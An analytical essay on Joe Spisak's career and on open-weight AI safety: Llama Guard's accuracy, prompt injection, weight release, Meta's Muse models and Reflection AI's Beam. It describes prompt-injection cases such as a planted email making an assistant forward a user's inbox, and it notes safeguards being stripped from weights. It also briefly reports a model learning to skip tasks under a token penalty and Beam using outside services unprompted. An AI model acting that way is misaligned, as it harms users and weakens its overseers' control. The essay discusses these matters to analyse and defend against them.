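Most real traffic is harmless, so even a false-alarm rate of 4 percent can block many harmless replies. If 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 replies were harmful, at these rates the guard would catch 93 of them, miss 7 and block 396 harmless ones. About four in five blocked replies would then be harmless. A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the guard blocks a reply, but it will then miss more harmful ones.

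Guards also tend to do best on their makers' own tests. Inan and colleagues scored the first Llama Guard on a scale where 1 is perfect and a higher score means fewer misses for a given share of false alarms. It got 0.945 for prompts on Meta's own test set, but 0.626 on ToxicChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's moderation service did worse on ToxicChat, at 0.588. Llama Guard's score fell partly because each test defines harm differently, and a developer with unusual rules will have the same problem.

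### Prompt injection

The first release offered little protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. For example, an email might contain a line telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The user is the victim of this attack, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user tries to get around the model's rules.

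The day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison complained that Meta's materials mentioned prompt injection only once, in the Responsible Use Guide, and wrongly described it as an attempt to get round content restrictions. In *Announcing Purple Llama*, Willison (2023) said he thought the problem was far more important than either of the things CyberSecEval measured. He suspected that Meta had said so little because, like everyone else, it had "no idea how to fix it yet".

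Seven months later, Meta corrected the description with Prompt Guard. It now defined injections as untrusted data meant to make a model follow unintended instructions, and the tool labelled them separately from jailbreaks. Prompt Guard is a partial defence. Meta trained it on known attacks and advises developers to train it further on examples from their own application. Prompt Guard 2 reads only 512 tokens at a time, so developers must split long documents and scan each piece. It also drops the separate injection label and classifies text only as "benign" or "malicious".

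Willison's hunch has held up fairly well. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which Spisak co-signed, still counted "limited defences against prompt-injection" among the field's main gaps. It describes a web assistant called Proxy that a single malicious email could cause to summarise all of a user's emails and send them to the attacker. Proxy had no defences, so the case shows why a filter is useful but isn't evidence of how well Prompt Guard works. The paper recommends also limiting what an assistant may do, for example by having it ask the user before it sends an email or spends money. These limits still help when the filter misses an attack.

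### The comparison with Linux

Spisak argued that openness improves security because academics and companies will red-team an open model, Meta will learn from what they find, and the next version will be better. He compared this to Linux, which he said is "much more secure when things are transparent and bugs can be pushed faster".

Openness helps outside researchers. Inan and colleagues could not score GPT-4 or Microsoft's moderation service on their main measure, because neither provides the probabilities behind its answers. Anyone can run that test on Llama Guard. François and colleagues write that a developer who controls the whole system is safe from a supplier's unexpected updates.

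The comparison with Linux is weaker for repairs. A programmer who finds a security flaw in Linux can point to the faulty lines, and others can check the correction by reading it. A model's fault is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. The usual remedy is more training, which may change other behaviour too.

Updates are a bigger difference. Linux patches reach most users through routine updates, but Meta can't recall or alter weights that someone has already downloaded. Old copies of Linux stay around too, but the owner of an unpatched server is usually the one at risk and has good reason to install the fix. Someone misusing a model wants to keep the fault and can keep using the old version indefinitely. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once.

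The Linux argument works for faults that hurt the person running the model, but not for faults that help somebody harm others. It works particularly well for guards, which developers can replace like any other software.

### Users who leave the safeguards out

An insurance company has good reason to install Llama Guard because it doesn't want its chatbot to produce hate speech, but a criminal who downloads the same Llama model can leave the guard out. Meta also trains its models to refuse harmful requests, though people who have the weights can remove that safeguard.

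This is the main safety objection to releasing weights, and free safety tools don't resolve it. The news report *The debate over open versus closed AI models is 'ridiculous'* (Hays, 2024) mentions accounts of Chinese researchers using Llama to build a model for military use. When an interviewer raised the safety issue with Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, he talked about the benefits of open source instead.

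Meta's better reply is that it tests for this kind of misuse before a release. For the 405B, it worked with outside experts to see whether the model would help people of low or moderate skill plan a chemical or biological attack more than the internet would. It found no "meaningful uplift", and reached the same conclusion about cyberattacks. Before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, Meta also used an automated tester that imitates a moderately skilled attacker over a long conversation. These are sensible tests, though Meta was judging its own product. Outsiders can also keep improving a model for years after its release with fine-tuning and new tools, and Meta can't withdraw the weights if its tests missed something.

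A second reply is that an open model adds little to what is already available. *CyberSecEval 3* concluded that Llama 3's risks were "comparable to other state-of-the-art open and closed source models". The comparison with closed models can only be about abilities, because their owners can ban a user or add a safeguard later. The comparison with other open models is more relevant, but it was weak for the 405B, which Meta itself called the first open model at the frontier. It has become much stronger since, because by late 2026 anyone could download far more capable Chinese models. Withdrawing the 405B would therefore achieve very little, even if it were possible. But this reply doesn't help in deciding whether to release a model that would be the strongest open one yet.

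François and colleagues argue more broadly that openness can improve safety through outside scrutiny and shared tools. They cite the US government's cybersecurity agency, which says security experts generally think published security tools help defenders more than attackers, who often get hold of such tools anyway. However, their paper covers accidents and misuse by people with little skill, and mostly leaves skilled and determined attackers for later work. It also lists research on safeguards that are hard to strip out of open weights. These safeguards would directly address the objection if the research succeeds, but they were still at the research stage in 2025.

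### What Spisak has not said about risk

When Sequoia's hosts asked Spisak for the main argument against open-sourcing Llama, he named competition and didn't mention misuse. The question was about Meta's own discussions, so he may just have been reporting what came up in them. The omission is still notable because Meta had published the results of its weapons tests on the same model two days earlier.

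Spisak has also co-written two texts on safety. One is a 2024 survey of the AI Alliance, an industry and research group whose safety work Meta and IBM led. Spisak, Greco and colleagues collected 110 responses and found that two-thirds of respondents had not seen a use too risky to deploy, a result they describe as "counter to many narratives". About half of the respondents worked for enterprises. They could judge their own chatbots and coding assistants, but those judgments don't cover what a stranger might do with downloaded weights. The EU's AI Act was the regulation most on respondents' minds, but Spisak and his colleagues take no position in their post on whether it is a good law.

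The other text, the paper by François and colleagues, criticises the military use of commercial AI models and names Meta, Spisak's employer at the time, among the companies offering theirs for national security work. The paper has twenty listed authors, so it may not reflect his opinion on every point. He has made no known public statement of his own on catastrophic risk from AI or on whether governments should restrict the release of model weights.

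## Leaving Meta for Reflection AI

Spisak's last job at Meta was as a product director in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division Mark Zuckerberg announced in June 2025 to make the company more competitive in AI. According to SXSW London, he led product work there on PyTorch, Llama's open-source programme and Meta's platform for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence). He then became Vice President of Product and Head of Open Source at Reflection AI, a New York startup that builds open-weight models.

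Spisak's move into Superintelligence Labs looks more like the result of a reorganisation than a new job. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Meta had put Llama in a unit called AGI Foundations, co-led by Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel. Meta created Superintelligence Labs within weeks. The Org lists Spisak as starting there in July 2023, two years before the division existed, so the date must belong to his earlier job in generative AI.

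The exact date of Spisak's departure isn't public. Meta's careers site profiled him as an employee in August 2025, and by June 2026 his SXSW London biography gave his Reflection title. The Org, an online directory, still listed him at Meta in February 2026, which suggests that he left in the spring, though such directories are often out of date. A spring departure would be close to Meta's launch of a closed flagship model in April 2026, but any connection is unconfirmed because he has made no known public statement about why he left.

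### Meta closes its flagship, then releases a version

After Llama 4's poor reception in April 2025, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. Wang's division rebuilt Meta's model from scratch over nine months, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026). The new model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 and powered Meta's assistant. Meta did not release the weights, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from its earlier open-source strategy.

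Wang gave safety as the reason. He told Bloomberg, in remarks relayed in Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, that the model had triggered "some high risk areas" early in training, "particularly around bio risk". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* supports him. Meta's testers judged that, without safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities had probably reached the company's "high risk" category. Meta then added several layers of protection and released the model inside its own products.

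This reasoning makes sense, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Spisak left out roughly this objection in his Sequoia interview. Wang's reason may not have been the only one, since a closed model also keeps competitors from copying expensive work.

Meta didn't present the closure as permanent. Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang* quotes an Axios report from the launch that Meta planned to release a version under an open-source licence. Meta released a small model first. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that Meta distilled from Muse, came out on 10 August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Hugging Face (2026), the company that hosts most open models, welcomed it as great news from "the OGs of open source LLMs".

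Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) followed on 15 October. Meta built the 816-billion-weight model for coding and agent work. It said the model had received extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release, and it promised a full evaluation report later. Meta didn't explain in the announcement how far the extra training addresses the biological risk that Wang had described.

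In 2024, Spisak told Sequoia that Zuckerberg was "really committed" to openness, but added that he would "never say never" about a change. He was right to hedge, because Meta later closed its flagship. Sixteen months passed between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, a long time for a startup that had planned its product around the next Llama. But Meta didn't give up open weights altogether, and returned to them about four months after the closed launch.

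The new terms show more about how Meta's position has changed. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that products built on Muse Spark Open must display its name. Companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement to sell access to the model as a service. Meta now runs its own service for developers who want to use its models, so it has a reason to restrict hosting companies, the same one Spisak saw behind Mistral's licence in 2024.

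### What Reflection AI is

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection in March 2024. The company first worked on agents that write software. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Reflection*, a note by one of its investors, describes a future in which developers direct autonomous coding agents. In 2025 Reflection launched Asimov, which helps engineers understand large codebases by drawing on the code, design documents and team discussions, according to the page for *RL for Autonomous Coding* (2025), a conference talk by Reflection researcher Chowdhery.

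By early 2026, Reflection AI's main aim was to build open models that could compete with China's. *Inside Reflection* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had raised more than $2 billion and that Antonoglou, its technology chief, hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" that year. In April, Laskin put the company's value at $25 billion, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). In May, Reflection agreed to supply models to the US Department of Energy and the Department of War. It then signed a $6.3 billion deal with SpaceX for computing power and a $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius.

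Those two deals total over three times what Reflection was known to have raised by February, so it will need much more investment or revenue. The forecasting company FutureSearch says Reflection had only about 230 staff in July. It also cites an October *Financial Times* report that Nvidia was in talks to invest more or buy the company. Nvidia is already an investor and sells the chips that Reflection trains on.

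Reflection AI's case for openness is close to Spisak's. The company cites Linux and the open protocols behind the internet as examples to follow. In its mission statement, which Forlini quotes, it says open systems are "also safer" because more researchers can find weaknesses and improve safeguards. This argument has the same flaw as Spisak's comparison with Linux, since Reflection can't fix copies of its models that people have already downloaded.

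The business case is harder than it was at Meta. Meta could give Llama away because it earned its money from advertising, while Reflection's business is AI itself. Reflection plans to charge for what surrounds the model, and lists open-source software for running agents, infrastructure to run them at scale (which it calls an "AI factory") and integration work for customers. That would fit Spisak's 2024 view that models are turning into a commodity and "the value is elsewhere". But Reflection still has to pay for training, while other companies can host the resulting model.

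His title covers both product and open source, but there is no known public account of his daily work. Reflection AI's *Product Manager* (2026), a job advertisement from May, says that its product managers work directly with researchers on what to build and are responsible for the open-source release. Spisak may well have overseen such work, but the excerpted duties are for a junior role, not his.

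### Beam

Reflection announced its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October, the day after Muse Spark Open came out. In August, FutureSearch had forecast that the release would most likely slip into 2027, because Reflection kept promising a model "later this year". Laskin and Antonoglou spoke to the press about Beam. No source credits Spisak with a particular role in the model.

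Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them for each token. It uses a *mixture-of-experts* design, which Meta had rejected for Llama 3. Many of the network's layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them.

Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active weight, so Beam needs about 46 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, needs 810 billion, nearly 18 times as many. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active weights, needs about 1.8 times as many as Beam.

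The machine must still hold every expert in memory, because the router may select any of them at any moment. Beam takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than the 405B, and about 500 at 8 bits. Reflection published compressed versions, which use less memory but lose some quality. Beam is therefore cheap to run for a company with many users and a well-equipped server, but it's too big for an ordinary computer.

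The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model writes. Marshall gives a simple example:

- One model charges $1 per million tokens and needs 30,000 tokens to fix a bug, which costs 3 cents.
- Another charges $2 per million but needs only 10,000 tokens, so the same fix costs 2 cents.

Reflection tried to make Beam efficient in this second way during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for good results. It reduced the reward when the model used unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that if a team does this naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up is the shortest answer. His remedy was to do a very large amount of training, until the model learned to give short, correct answers.

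On raw ability, Beam is behind the best Chinese models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, lists the scores that Reflection published on two tests of practical work:

| Model | Developer's country | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | US | 80.1 | 44.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 81.0 | 44.0 |
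| Kimi K3 | China | 88.3 | not reported |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 90.6 | 74.2 |

Beam is about level with GLM 5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in July and had replaced by August. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*, reports that Beam beat an American rival, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, by 80.9 to 77.6 on SWE-bench Verified, another coding test. Beam is a respectable first model, but well short of what Antonoglou had hoped for in February.

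Reflection's stronger claim is that Beam matches GLM 5.2 on reasoning tests with a quarter to a third of the computing. It estimated computing by multiplying twice the number of active weights by the average number of tokens written. As Pogorelec points out, this leaves out reading the prompt and the overheads of serving users, so a customer's bill may look quite different. Marshall adds that Reflection's efficiency chart omits DeepSeek, a serious gap because DeepSeek is far ahead on the scores above. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis did say that early signs suggested Beam was among the most token-efficient open models for its ability.

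### Apache 2.0 and the safeguards

Reflection released Beam under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. Unlike Llama's licence, it has no limit on large companies, no naming rule and no acceptable-use policy. Users may modify Beam and sell the result if they include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. A user who sues claiming that Beam infringes a patent loses the patent rights the licence grants. Llama's licence has a broader version of this condition. Reflection can't withdraw these terms from Beam, though it can choose different ones for its next model.

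The licence meets the usual open-source standard for software, which Llama's never did. But Meta could point to a broken contract if somebody used Llama for a banned purpose. Reflection gave up that option by dropping the use policy, though such a policy was never likely to stop a determined criminal.

For safety and alignment, Reflection trained a second model from the same starting point as Beam, then used distillation to combine the two. It was still red-teaming Beam on 5 October, and planned to publish its safety results with the weights and open-source its internal safety tests.

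Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the release also included tools that measure how customisation changes Beam's abilities and safeguards. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. A bank that fine-tunes Beam on its own documents could run the tools before and after to see whether the model had become easier to misuse. Like Llama Guard, the tools help only people who want to keep the safeguards.

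Some of Beam's behaviour also surprised its makers. It got better at browsing the web during a training stage that included no browsing tasks. With web access, it began consulting other language models and using outside services to read text in documents. Pogorelec calls this useful in an agent, but suggests that companies log what Beam does before giving it access to a network.

### His advice against pre-training

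In 2024 Spisak told founders not to pre-train their own models, and within two years he had joined a startup that does. The move mostly fits his advice, which was for companies that needed a model to build something else, whereas Reflection's product is the model itself. Companies can adapt open models only if someone trains them first. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* makes a similar point when it says that open weights let startups build on advanced models "without training one from scratch".

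Two things have changed since he gave the advice. One is that pre-training a useful model takes less computing. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same rule of thumb as for Llama (six operations per active weight per token). That is less than a tenth of what the 405B needed. Pre-training took under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia chips. The reinforcement learning that followed used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or at least 1.7 times as much chip time. Pre-training, the stage Spisak warned about, was therefore the smaller part of Beam's training, though both stages were far beyond an ordinary startup's budget.

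The source of good open models has also changed. In 2024 an American startup that took his advice would naturally have chosen Llama. According to Forlini, by October 2026 the most used open models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Tencent, followed by Nvidia.

Americans now often discuss open models in terms of competition with China. The question in the headline of Forlini's article was whether Beam could be America's best chance to compete. Nvidia argues that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem that reaches every part of the economy, and it wants Americans to have more control over the technology they rely on. Nvidia also makes chips and has invested in Reflection, so it stands to gain from more American open models. Concerns about competition and control may help explain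 why investors and government departments would support such a company, but Spisak isn't known to have said whether they influenced him.

This doesn't mean his original advice was bad. A startup that fine-tuned a Chinese model in 2026 would have had a better model than most companies could train themselves, usually at a lower cost. But his advice lacked a warning that the supply of open models might come to depend on a few companies in another country.

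### Investments and advisory roles

The Org lists Spisak as an angel investor in General Reasoning, Evertune AI, Answer.AI and EvolutionaryScale, and as an adviser to LMArena, Vijil and Reflection AI. His SXSW London biography also says he invests in and advises startups, with a focus on frontier AI, open models and developer tools, but doesn't name any.

Of the companies on The Org's list, only EvolutionaryScale also appears in his PyTorch Foundation biography. Anthropic isn't on the list, and the evidence for his link to it is his 2024 PyTorch Conference biography, which includes it among companies he had backed or advised. Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, so this is probably his own account. It doesn't make clear whether he invested in Anthropic, and the size of his investments isn't public.

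Spisak's link to Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, is consistent with his view that open and closed companies can both do well. It also means he may profit if closed models win. His role at LMArena is more awkward because LMArena ranks competing models by users' votes, and he has worked for two companies that make models. There is no sign that he influenced any ranking.

The Org's page lists the advisory role at Reflection alongside his job at Meta. If that is accurate, he was advising a developer of open models while he still worked on Llama, and he knew the company before he joined it. Neither company is known to have confirmed the arrangement, and the page could have mixed an old job with a new one.
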